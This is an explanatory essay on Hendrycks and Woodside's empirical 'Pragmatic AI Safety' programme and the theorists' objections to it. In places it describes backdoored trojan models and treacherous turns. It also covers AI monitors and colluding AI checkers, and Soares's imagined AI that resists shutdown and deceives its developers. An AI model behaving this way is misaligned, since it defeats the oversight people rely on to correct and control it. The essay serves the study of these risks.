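# Dan Hendrycks's case for empirical machine-learning safety over abstract alignment theory

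## What Hendrycks and Woodside proposed in 2022

*Pragmatic AI Safety* is a sequence of posts that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published in 2022 on online forums about AI risk, and also the name of the approach they argued for. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Hendrycks and Woodside cared most about existential risk, the chance that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. They thought that people who want to lower that risk should work as machine-learning researchers already do: take a small problem that anyone can test today, agree on how to score it, and improve the score step by step. Much of the earlier research on this risk used mathematics or verbal argument to study what would make a future AI safe if it were far more intelligent than people.

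In 2022 Hendrycks was in the fourth and final year of a PhD in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Woodside was a third-year undergraduate at Yale, on leave to work with Hendrycks. Both thought AI could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks had gone into AI to reduce existential risk, and Woodside had come to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Hendrycks also had standing in ordinary machine learning. He had devised GELU, a small mathematical function that many language models use, during a week he spent trying to improve AI performance in general so that he could earn the freedom to choose his own research.

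Hendrycks has since led the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit organisation for research and advocacy. One of the guiding principles on its *Research Projects* page closely matches the 2022 posts: the Center does not pursue research that makes models safer by making them more capable in general. Hendrycks has also come to favour blunter policies. Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked them for years. According to the panel's moderator, Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier.

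### The two camps they saw

Hendrycks and Woodside began by describing how quickly machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, had advanced. In 2012, researchers trained AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition system, on two graphics processors. By 2022, the leading models took thousands. Safety research had not grown at a similar pace. Hendrycks went by hand through the few thousand papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences, and judged that about 2% concerned safety. He and Woodside wanted more than 30%.

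Hendrycks and Woodside called the older, more mathematical kind of safety research pre-paradigmatic, a term from the philosophy of science for a field whose members do not yet agree on the main questions, the methods or what would count as an answer. The term was neutral enough that many theorists used it for their own work. But Hendrycks and Woodside thought that this research had made little progress and could not take in many new people. It also concerned risks from systems that did not yet exist. And deep learning, the branch of machine learning built on large neural networks, did not lend itself to the exact and universal mathematical descriptions that some theorists wanted.

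The description fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, though Hendrycks and Woodside named no institution at this point. MIRI was for many years the main center of theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. Its researchers worked on what they called agent foundations, a mathematical account of goals, reasoning and agency developed before, or separately from, work on particular AI systems. In textbook theories of rational choice, an agent is outside its world and has unlimited time to think. A real AI is a physical part of the world it reasons about, may be able to change its own program or build a successor, and has to act on mathematical questions it has not had time to settle. MIRI's researchers asked how such an agent should reason, and whether anyone could describe, even in theory, an agent that pursues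 a goal and still lets people correct it or switch it off.

MIRI's researchers had a practical reason for starting with theory. An AI that passes every test while it is weaker than its testers may have the aims its makers wanted, or it may have other aims that have so far led to the same behaviour. If nobody can state precisely what separates these cases, more tests of the same kind will not settle the matter, and a mistake with a system more capable than humanity could leave no chance to try again. MIRI's researchers have compared the situation to aiming a rocket at the moon before anyone has worked out the laws of motion. They hoped theory would clear up enough confusion for engineers to know what they were trying to build, though they did not expect it to yield a finished design. On this view, a lack of measurable results is a weaker objection than it sounds to a machine-learning researcher,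 because early work on a confusing question often produces nothing measurable.

By 2022, safety teams at AI companies had turned to experiments on deep learning. Hendrycks and Woodside approved of the concrete problems and quick feedback, but complained that these teams often failed to distinguish safety from general capabilities, broad abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning. A model with more of these abilities is better at almost everything, including causing harm. One common method is to ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on their choices. People tend to prefer a smarter model, so the training rewards ability along with good conduct, and a company can count the whole improvement as safety.

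### Three pillars

The approach rests on precedents from machine-learning research, on minimal capabilities externalities, and on a view of the whole sociotechnical system.

By precedents Hendrycks and Woodside meant the working habits that had, in their view, let an imperfect research community solve one technical problem after another, from colouring old photographs to predicting the shapes of proteins. They listed six:

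- Researchers break long-term goals down into microcosms, simpler problems that resemble the hard one closely enough to teach something about it.
- Many people can work on the subproblems together and improve on each other's results.
- The field measures contributions objectively.
- Its priorities form a portfolio, with no single favourite.
- Researchers have to convince anonymous reviewers that their work has value.
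- Success depends on a long track record.

Objective measurement usually means a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring them, which lets anyone compare two methods directly. Hendrycks had led the work on MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine. Machine-learning researchers are good at adding whatever features a benchmark measures, and Hendrycks and Woodside reasoned that researchers could add safety features in the same way once someone had defined them well enough to score. The argument depends on having such definitions, but a theorist at MIRI could accept everything about machine learning's record and still reply that nobody yet knows how to define the properties that matter most.

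A capabilities externality is the unwanted advance in general capabilities that safety research causes. Safety and capability often rise together. For example, a model that understands the world better is less likely to do damage by accident, but it is also more powerful. If thousands of new safety researchers each make AI slightly more capable, the growth of the field brings the danger nearer. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted safety researchers to leave work on general capabilities to everyone else, and to show by measurement rather than intuition that their methods did not raise general capabilities.

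This sometimes meant splitting a goal into parts. A truthful AI needs accurate beliefs, appropriate confidence in them and a disposition to report them as they are. Because accuracy is a general capability, Hendrycks and Woodside recommended in the fifth post that researchers work on honesty, the narrower aim that a model should assert only what it believes. They treated appropriate confidence as a separate problem.

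The sociotechnical pillar covers what surrounds an AI system, including laws, commercial pressures and, above all, the safety culture of the people who build it. Researchers on AI risk often ask how a project directly reduces a specific danger. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this question well meant but too narrow, because accidents in complex systems tend to have many interacting causes, some of them remote. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had already pointed to Boeing, which took shortcuts on the design of the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors and pressured inspectors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. A technical fix does little good if a company has reasons to leave it out. Hendrycks and Woodside faulted both the theorists and the industry teams for neglecting this pillar, and they wanted to reach the wider machine-learning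 community, including researchers in China.

### The problems they recommended

The 2021 paper also supplied most of the research programme. Hendrycks wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. They sorted the open problems under four headings and wrote for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. In the fifth post of the sequence, Hendrycks and Woodside covered many of the same problems and said openly that concern about existential risk motivated the work. They gave each area up to three marks each for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how readily researchers could make progress on it). The table gives the tractability marks in brackets.

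| Heading | Aim in the 2021 paper | Areas in the 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Models that withstand attackers and rare, extreme events | Adversarial robustness (2) |
| Monitoring | Detecting misuse and unexpected abilities, and knowing when to trust a model's predictions | Anomaly detection (2), interpretable uncertainty (2), trojan horse models (2), transparency (1) |
| Alignment | Models that represent hard-to-specify human values and pursue them safely | Power-averseness (2), honest AI (2), moral decision-making (2), automated moral philosophy (1) |
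| External Safety, later Systemic Safety | Using machine learning against dangers in the surroundings of AI systems, such as cyberattacks | Cyberdefence (3), better judgement among political leaders (2), cooperative AI (1) |

These marks are modest for a programme that Hendrycks and Woodside recommended as tractable. Only cyberdefence received all three, and they described it as an application of machine learning that might need no new fundamental research. For automated moral philosophy, they listed what researchers were doing at the time as "Nothing."

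Research on trojan horse models illustrates the method. Theorists had long worried about a treacherous turn, in which an AI with the wrong goals behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once they can no longer stop it. Nobody can safely run that experiment, but researchers can plant a hidden behaviour in an ordinary model by adding doctored examples to its training data. In an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a face-recognition system works normally until someone wearing a particular piece of jewellery approaches, then lets that person into the building. Other researchers try to detect the planted behaviour. The two groups can repeat the exercise with better-hidden trojans and measure the results, which gives the field a benchmark for a problem that began as a thought experiment.

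Hendrycks and Woodside set out objections to each of their research areas, and those to trojan research are serious. Most trojans at the time only made a model misclassify an image, while real deception could be far more complicated. A model that came to deceive people by itself might also hide the fact quite differently from one that somebody had tampered with, so tools that catch trojans might miss it. There is a similar doubt about adversarial robustness, the study of inputs designed to fool a model, which is also included because of an analogy. If one AI learns to score how well an outcome fits human values and a second AI tries to maximise the score, the second has a strong incentive to find the first one's mistakes, much as an attacker finds an image that fools a classifier. But most researchers in that area studied small changes to images, and Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that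 little of this work had so far carried over to text.

Power-seeking was mentioned only in passing in 2021, but avoiding it became a separate area in 2022. Honesty moved from Monitoring to Alignment. The fourth heading, originally External Safety, became Systemic Safety, a change Hendrycks and colleagues also made in another version of the 2021 abstract. The list has lasted better than many plans from 2022. When Hendrycks called for a pause in 2026, Constantin reported, he suggested that companies use the time to make their models more reliable and secure, close jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors, and help patch critical infrastructure. Nearly all of this would fit under Robustness, Monitoring or Systemic Safety.

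### A complement to existing work

In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and Woodside said they meant their approach to "stand alongside current approaches, rather than replace them." They argued that because nobody knew what the first very powerful AI would look like, the field should pursue several approaches, even if each researcher did best to specialise. They compared this to diversifying investments. One commenter questioned the comparison, because investors diversify to get a steadier return, even if they expect a lower one, whereas people working on existential risk want the largest expected reduction in it. The commenter still leaned towards a mixed portfolio, because a field learns more by trying several things.

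Their tone towards theory was less accommodating than the offer. They wrote that deep learning was too unpredictable for armchair research to have much chance of success, and they warned against asymptotic reasoning, which judges a safety method by assuming an AI of unlimited intelligence. Hendrycks kept to this line in his later textbook, where he tells readers in the *Conclusion* to the chapter on complex systems not to think of AI safety as a mathematical puzzle with a permanent solution. A theorist could accept this and still want mathematical work on safety.

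Some empirical researchers might have read the posts as approval of the work they were already doing. One reader objected that the second post seemed to imply that machine-learning researchers could make real progress on safety without changing what they did. The reply was that the post described how the field gains knowledge and did not propose safety techniques, and that its authors strongly opposed advancing capabilities in the name of safety.

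Hendrycks and Woodside planned *Pragmatic AI Safety* as a sequence of six posts. The first introduces the three pillars, and the second is a long survey of the machine-learning field, covering its metrics, conferences and past progress. The third is about complex systems and the social causes of safety, and the fourth is about choosing tractable research while avoiding capabilities externalities. These two were originally one post. The fifth is the list of open problems. They promised a sixth, with advice on how to do good research and navigate the field, but the sequence's index lists only five posts, and the sixth seems never to have been added.

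## Evidence from the history of machine learning and safety engineering

In the second post of the sequence, Hendrycks and Woodside looked at how machine learning had advanced and argued that experiments get further than theory on deep learning. In the third, they looked at what engineers had learned from accidents in other high-risk industries and argued that technical work of any kind is only part of safety.

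### Metrics and microcosms

The first argument, from Hendrycks and Woodside, is that machine-learning researchers make progress on a problem once someone has given it a metric, a score that ranks one system above another. Designing a metric requires reducing the problem to a manageable form. Researchers can then use the score to detect improvements that would otherwise be too small to notice. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred automatic scoring to human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent. They thought that anyone starting on a new problem should begin by defining a good metric.

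Hendrycks and Woodside's main example of a microcosm, a simplified version of a harder problem, is ImageNet, an old collection of labelled photographs in which a system has to name what each picture shows. Most researchers worked on it because a method that did well on ImageNet usually did well on harder visual tasks too, such as finding every object in a scene. Some of the parts they developed also helped with text and speech, including the residual connection, which carries a signal past some of a network's layers. Hendrycks and Woodside compared a microcosm to a wind tunnel, where a designer can work on a racing bicycle without holding a race. They added that some simplified problems leave out too much to be useful, including certain gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves around a board of squares.

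Researchers know that ImageNet was a good microcosm because they tried methods that worked on it on other tasks, and the gains carried over. Safety researchers cannot do the same for the dangers that worried Hendrycks and Woodside most, because there are no past AI takeovers to check a deception benchmark against. They have to argue that the benchmark resembles the real danger, which brings back some of the verbal reasoning that metrics were supposed to replace.

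### Computer vision and the limits of theory

Hendrycks and Woodside's chief example of theory failing is computer vision. In the 1980s, researchers treated it as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability and control theory. In the 1990s they largely finished the geometric analysis, and methods that learn from data became popular again. Recognition improved considerably in the 2000s, and in the 2010s deep learning took over, helped by large image collections and much more computing power. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that many extremely clever people had spent years on mathematics that the problem did not need. They compared this to beginning with differential geometry in order to build a mail-delivery robot. They thought symbolic AI, which relied on hand-written rules and search, had a similar history.

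Their own charts show that progress in object detection had stalled for a year or two before deep learning arrived, and that deep learning then merely continued the earlier trend. Progress stalled again in 2017, and this plateau lasted longer than any before deep learning. Adversarial robustness, one of the safety problems they recommended working on, had improved only slowly even though researchers had agreed on how to measure it, so a metric can make progress visible without causing it.

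Hendrycks and Woodside classed deep learning as mostly engineering, in which people often build something long before anyone can explain it. They dated the steam engine to 1695 and thermodynamics to 1824, more than a century later. They wrote that deep learning had few theories and that those gave little practical guidance. Many apparent regularities stopped holding after a few years, although transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, kept performing better as they got larger. Researchers could not easily explain why residual connections worked, even after using them for years. New abilities also appeared without warning. Researchers could not easily train BERT, an early language model, to do addition, but they could train RoBERTa, a similar model that had learned from ten times as much data.

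Hendrycks and Woodside reasoned that if researchers cannot explain a success afterwards, they have little chance of predicting one. Because most reasonable ideas fail, they argued, running an experiment is nearly always quicker than thinking about how it will turn out. This was their main reason for doubting whiteboard research on safety. They applied the same reasoning to capabilities work, arguing that in such an unpredictable field, nobody should spend years making AI more powerful in the hope of some particular safety benefit later.

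Hendrycks and Woodside also compared new methods in machine learning to tsunamis that wash the old ones away. Almost nothing from language processing before BERT still mattered in 2022, and few vision techniques from before AlexNet had any influence. Many leading researchers also lost their standing, because their skill in mathematics and statistics was of little use in deep learning. Datasets, research communities and safety culture, however, survive a change of method. Hendrycks and Woodside argued that someone worried about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that still worked in 2022, but could have built a lasting dataset or drawn in students who would be professors by then.

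One could also use the same history to argue for research that depends on no particular method, since its results should remain useful as methods are replaced. MIRI's work on agent foundations aimed at results of that kind. The failures that Hendrycks and Woodside listed were failed attempts to make machines see or to improve their capabilities in other ways. They are weaker evidence about theories of what would make a powerful system safe, because few people had worked on such theories and nobody had a finished one to test.

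### Two experiments on peer review

Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that peer review was inconsistent in machine learning, the field they wanted safety researchers to copy. They cited a 2014 experiment in which the organisers of the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Hendrycks and Woodside reported that each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%.

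Both numbers are estimates by Price (2014) in *The NIPS Experiment*, a blog post from the week after the conference. Price knew that the committees had disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers, and assumed that each had accepted the intended 22.5%, or 37 to 38 papers. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the experiment, reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that one committee had actually accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common. Each committee had therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, compared with about 74% expected by chance. Lawrence had already explained in *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment* that figures like Price's came from using the acceptance rate of the whole conference.

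The corrected figure shows slightly less disagreement between reviewers, and a later experiment supports it. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, in which 50.6% of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. The committees agreed far less about which papers deserved talks or other special attention. One committee in each pair picked 29 such papers in all, the other picked 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

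Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence also checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. The reviewers' quality scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers and a weak correlation among rejected ones. The most cited of the rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

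This is awkward for Hendrycks and Woodside, who had credited machine learning's success partly to researchers having to convince anonymous reviewers. They called peer review's flaws serious and described how authors get past reviewers by improving one score while quietly making another worse, or by leaving out a harder dataset. They still thought peer review better than the alternatives, because young researchers need blunt criticism from strangers and people write stronger papers when they expect it.

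They also used the experiment to support their own side, arguing that if experts cannot tell which new ideas are good by reading about them, a field should not rely on thought alone and has to wait for the test of time. This is reasonable for capabilities research, because many people try a new method and drop it if it does not help. A safeguard against a rare disaster is harder to test this way, because it may stay in use for years with a fatal flaw before a situation arises that would expose it. Safety researchers therefore need good reviewers more than capabilities researchers do, and the experiments give little reason to think they have them.

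### Does success at capabilities carry over to safety?

Morgan Rogers, the reader who had complained that the second post asked machine-learning researchers to change very little, accepted that metrics had driven progress in machine learning and that theory had often failed to. But Rogers thought this was irrelevant to safety unless the whole problem came down to finding good metrics for safe behaviour. Rogers also saw the mystery of residual connections, which Hendrycks and Woodside had taken as a reason to experiment, as a reason to want a theory. People need to understand a system well enough to notice risks that its benchmarks do not cover.

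The reply was presumably by Woodside, since it carried a note that Hendrycks had not reviewed it. The author argued that far more people had worked on capabilities than on safety, so capabilities research was the best available evidence about what kinds of research can shape these systems. Mathematical proofs had contributed little to capabilities, he argued, and so would probably contribute little to safety. He agreed that a usable theory would give firmer guarantees than trial and error. He did not accept that iterative engineering could never make AI safe, but he conceded that if that were true, its success elsewhere would not matter and people should work mainly on theory, though they should still expect theory to fail too.

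Rogers answered that theory had shaped machine learning for decades, and that researchers had moved away from it because learning from data produced more capable systems. Rogers argued that safety might require giving up some of that capability, just as privacy rules keep useful data away from a model. Rogers also said that people had used theoretical arguments to predict failures that later happened, and that researchers regularly work out attacks on image classifiers in theory before trying them on real systems. Rogers thought that plenty of people were already doing iterative engineering, and that theoretical work could use some of their experience.

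Rogers named no specific papers, and predicting a failure is easier than preventing one. But Rogers's point fits Hendrycks and Woodside's own practice better than they admitted in their reply. The trojan research they recommended addresses a problem that came from theorists. In the second post, they had described a division of labour in which artists supply ideas, philosophers make them more precise, and scientists then work towards solutions.

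The concession about iteration is the most important point in the exchange. Trial and error works when researchers can see an error, survive it and try again. They nearly always can in capabilities research, where a bad translation, for example, is obvious and does little harm. If the same is true of the most dangerous AI systems, machine learning's record is strong evidence for Hendrycks and Woodside's approach. But if a system can hide its failures, or if the first serious one is fatal, the record comes from a different kind of problem. Theorists at MIRI expect this of an AI far more intelligent than people. The history of image recognition cannot settle the matter, because no image classifier has posed this difficulty.

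### Accidents, safety culture and the portfolio

In the third post, Hendrycks and Woodside discussed complex systems, such as power grids and ant colonies. These have many interacting parts, and nobody can work out how the whole will behave by studying each part alone. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that deep-learning models, the companies that build them, and the research community were also complex systems.

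Accident investigators used to trace a chain of events back to a single root cause. In many industries they now look for all the conditions that made the accident more likely, including schedules, incentives and managers' attitudes. Hendrycks and Woodside drew on the work of Charles Perrow, Todd La Porte and Nancy Leveson, who studied accidents and safety in dangerous technologies. Leveson considered safety culture the most important thing to fix to prevent more accidents. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, many machine-learning researchers in 2022 rolled their eyes at the mention of alignment. The two did not think warnings would change this. They argued that top researchers care more about interesting problems than about money, so safety needed funding, prizes and well-defined tasks that those researchers would enjoy.

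They acknowledged that nobody could test these influences on AI risk with a randomised trial. A trial needs many outcomes to compare, and nobody could observe further outcomes after an existential catastrophe. They relied instead on what had helped in similar industries. This is sensible, but it is reasoning by analogy and lacks the metrics and quick feedback they had praised in the second post.

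Another reader thought the third post was too critical of reductionism, the method of explaining a whole by its parts. Epidemic models, for example, handle complex feedback with statistics and repeated calculation. They don't provide certainty, but the reader thought only pure mathematics and logic could.

Hendrycks and Woodside also drew their argument for a portfolio of research from complex systems. One commenter doubted their comparison with investment because investors diversify to reduce variance. The commenter added that the first few people in a field probably make each other more productive and later arrivals add less, but that AI safety was so small it might not have reached that point. The commenter also noted that people do better work in some areas than in others, and that if alignment research lowers the risk only once it is fully mature, the field might do best to put everything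 into the approach that best fits the most likely route to very powerful AI.

Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that the factors behind safety multiply, so neglecting one undermines the rest. This is a better argument than the one from finance. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a good outcome needs both a working method, which has a 50% chance, and a company willing to use it, which has a 10% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 5%. Raising the first to 90% brings the total to 9%, while raising the second to 50% brings it to 25%. Someone who cares only about the expected result, and not its variance, therefore still has good reason to work on the neglected factor.

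This supports spreading effort across technical work, culture and law, all of which have to go well. It is weaker support for pursuing several rival technical approaches, where one success might be enough. For those, Hendrycks and Woodside cited uncertainty. They also thought the safety community had already made a mistake by putting much of its effort for years into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, while most of machine learning was moving to other kinds of deep learning. A more recent essay, *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), makes a similar case. Its author expects no single brilliant idea to solve the problem and recommends several layers of protection, each covering some of the gaps in the others.

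### When the same argument counts against experiments

Jacob Steinhardt, in whose Berkeley lab Hendrycks did his PhD, extended the argument from complex systems and credited Hendrycks as an early proponent of it. After GPT-4's release, Steinhardt argued that neural networks are complex adaptive systems, whose parts adjust to one another and to their surroundings, and that ordinary engineering methods work poorly on such systems. For example, a city that builds a highway to relieve congestion may attract so many new drivers that traffic gets worse. Engineers like spare components, but when several parts of a network do the same job, researchers find it harder to work out what any one of them does.

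Steinhardt warned against a form of iteration in which developers first train a model with error-prone human judges and then improve the judging step by step. Steinhardt thought this dangerous because the model could learn to fool the weak judges and get better at it as they improved. Starting with good oversight would be safer, because successful deception would then require a sudden large change in behaviour. A reader objected that most of Steinhardt's examples were single attempts at control, and that people who try repeatedly learn from the results. Both may be right, since people learn something about a traffic system from repeated attempts to control it, but the system may also adapt to get round the controls, as repeated low doses of an antibiotic can make bacteria resistant.

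Hendrycks later used the argument against mechanistic interpretability, a popular kind of empirical research that attempts to reverse-engineer a trained model by finding the neurons and circuits responsible for what it does. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers), Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) called for putting fewer resources into it. They argued that meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and researchers should not expect to understand a model neuron by neuron. A model that takes up terabytes probably would not need to be so big if a paragraph could capture how it works, and a short summary will tend to leave out the unusual cases where much of the danger lies.

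They supported this with a track record:

- In 2020, researchers tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. The maps barely changed when the researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
- In 2021, others found a neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. On a different dataset it responded to other kinds.
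- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on one ability of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Its explanation held up less well after a slight change in the format of the task.
- In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking a model's activity down into simpler features. They had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

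All of this research was experimental, and much of it used the current models and quick tests that Hendrycks recommends. His objection is therefore broader than a dislike of mathematics. Hendrycks and Hiscott described a long-running split between "neats", who want tidy explanations, and "scruffies", who are content with whatever works. They placed mechanistic interpretability with the neats. Hendrycks had been fairly consistent about this, as he and Woodside had already rated transparency low on tractability in 2022.

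The essay's alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. Hendrycks had helped develop this method, so he was comparing a rival programme with his own, and he described the rival's failures in much more detail. The argument about terabytes is also weaker than it looks, because a safety researcher may need to know only one thing about a model, such as whether it is lying. The answer to that could be short, a possibility that representation engineering also depends on.

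Neel Nanda, who ran the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, took a milder view in an interview that July. He had stopped hoping to reverse-engineer models completely, and agreed that they were too messy for anyone to guarantee that a given model was not deceptive. But he thought partial understanding was still useful as one safety tool among many.

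## The dispute over reasoning from a future superintelligence

In the fourth post of the sequence, Hendrycks and Woodside argued against asymptotic reasoning, in which someone dismisses a safeguard because an infinitely powerful adversary would defeat it. They thought the reasoning came from sound intuitions but that people took it too far.

Asymptotic reasoning can also make people complacent. Some argued that nobody needs to teach ethics to AI, because a sufficiently intelligent system will understand ethics anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside considered this the same mistake. An AI might judge ordinary cases well and still give bad answers in unfamiliar ones, or when another powerful AI is trying to fool it.

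### Goodhart's law and AI systems that check each other

Much of the pessimism about safeguards rests on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone uses it as a target. If an AI maximises a score that stands for human welfare, it will look for ways to raise the score without improving welfare, and a more intelligent AI will find more of them. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted this tendency, but they did not think Goodhart's law proved that every measure must collapse, which would mean that nobody could safely give a powerful AI any goal. They took the law as a reason for designers to include several different goods in an AI's objective, and to make errors in the objective smaller or harder to exploit as AI gets better at exploiting them.

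Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted other systems to monitor AI. Large companies pursue profit, sometimes by unsavoury means, but they rarely hire hitmen to kill their competitors' executives, because governments punish murder. For AI, they suggested lie detectors, watchdog systems and filters that block attempts to gain power. If the attacking AI becomes much more capable, the defending AI can too, so it makes no sense to imagine an attacker with unlimited capabilities facing today's defences. The important questions are how the two compare and which is improving faster. Someone who thinks such checks must fail has to believe either that attack will always beat defence or that the AI systems will collude. Hendrycks and Woodside took collusion seriously and hoped that research on honesty would make it less likely.

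Hendrycks and Woodside responded similarly to an argument about loopholes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had pointed out that people have written tax laws for 6,000 years and that multinational companies still get round them. They replied that tax law consists of rules, which have to be clear in advance. Criminal law also uses standards, such as "reasonable" and "intent", which a judge or jury applies case by case. A guilty defendant may go free because the evidence is weak, but rarely because of a loophole in the definition of homicide. Neural networks can learn such vague concepts, so one AI could hold another to a standard.

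This works only if the defendant is not much more intelligent than the court. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged this, and concluded that nobody should let one system get far ahead of all the others. Theorists doubt that people will be able to prevent it. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the danger of extinction from AI, expects AI to pass human ability quickly. It points out that, within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A superintelligent AI could also prepare many ways of taking control at once, and would need only one to work.

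### Objections to starting with a superintelligence

Hendrycks and Woodside had four objections to research that begins by assuming a superintelligence and asks how to prove it safe:

- **Tractability:** Proofs of safety would be ideal, but deep learning has resisted theory, and security engineers manage without such guarantees. Nobody has proved that RSA, an encryption method central to internet security, is unbreakable.
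- **Missed opportunities:** Nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent, so researchers have nothing definite to test and can hardly tell whether they are making progress. They also tend to plan safety features for a finished superintelligence instead of building them into earlier systems.
- **A single opponent:** This research usually assumes one superintelligence working against humanity. There could be several that restrain each other. An AI could also threaten humanity earlier, by surpassing people in one area such as designing biological weapons.
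- **Neglect of people and institutions:** Abstract research does little for the safety culture of the engineers who will build powerful AI. In a crisis, policymakers will want methods that have already stood the test of time.

They still thought it could be useful to imagine an all-powerful AI, as long as not every research agenda started there.

The complaint about proof does not apply to every theorist. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in June 2022 that trying to get provable guarantees was "silly". He would call an AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think alignment was extraordinarily difficult, and compared it to mastering any other scientific field. He was pessimistic mainly because almost nobody was working on what he saw as its central problems.

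### Small improvements and the need for independence

Hendrycks and Woodside preferred to think of safety as increasing the resources an adversary needs to attack. Military and information-security specialists combine many imperfect defences until the most worrying attacks take more resources than they are worth, and rarely look for a defence that nobody can break. Hendrycks and Woodside disagreed with people who say safety is all or nothing because humanity has only one chance. They argued that although extinction either happens or does not, its probability can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and people can keep lowering it. They considered moving from 99.9% to 99.99% safe highly valuable.

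Suppose companies deploy powerful AI systems 1,000 times, and each deployment independently has a 99.9% chance of avoiding disaster. The chance that all of them avoid disaster is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Raising each deployment's chance to 99.99% looks negligible for a single deployment, but it raises the overall chance to about 90%.

The gain depends on the failures being independent. If every deployment runs a copy of the same model, and a hidden flaw would make all the copies fail together, they amount to a single trial. The improvement then raises the chance of no disaster only from 99.9% to 99.99%. Those odds look much better than they would with independent failures, but nobody could learn them from the systems' record, because every deployment would go well until they all failed.

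A safeguard that fails in one situation out of 10,000 protects well against accidents but poorly against a capable adversary that can easily search for that situation. Rarer flaws take longer to find, which supports Hendrycks and Woodside's point about the effort an attack requires. But rarity helps only if searching is difficult or risky for the AI, for example because people are likely to catch it trying.

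### The sharp left turn

Within months of the sequence, several theorists published arguments against relying on trial and error. They addressed the same case for learning from weaker systems, though they were not replying to Hendrycks and Woodside.

Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI would at some point become able to master subjects such as physics and bioengineering, far beyond anything in its training. The good behaviour its developers had trained into it would not carry over. He compared this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, and it produced animals that enjoyed food and sex. When some of them became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they still ate and had sex for enjoyment rather than to spread their genes, and they invented condoms.

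Soares argued that accurate reasoning helps with almost every task, so many kinds of training push an AI towards the same abilities. Nothing similar pushes its aims towards those of its developers, because good reasoning serves almost any aim. An AI will also usually achieve its aims better if nobody switches it off, so greater ability gives it a reason to stop obeying them.

Soares imagined a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games. The AI learns this easily and also gives good answers to moral questions, so the company concludes that alignment is simple. After the "sharp left turn", the AI resists shutdown and deceives the company when that is useful. If Soares is right, a microcosm of the kind Hendrycks and Woodside recommended could give excellent results and still provide no evidence about the danger.

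This makes his prediction hard to test. Soares acknowledged the problem and said that doubters would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late. He thought a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he only hoped to recognise those thresholds when he saw them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, made a related argument in *AGI Ruin*, also in June 2022. He wrote that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone, because nobody would survive a failure to try again. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed, but thought Yudkowsky often confused this with the claim that researchers can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Hendrycks and Woodside's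 programme depends only on the second claim being false.

Soares later gave a reason to doubt that those earlier lessons would help much. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he imagined people who want to know whether Bob would abuse power as dictator of their country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town, but Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up or refuse him the job. The test would therefore reveal little about what he would do with an army. Soares thought a theory of how minds work could help people predict this, but such a theory could also fail in new conditions, as Newton's mechanics, despite its superb predictions, fails for objects moving close to the speed of light.

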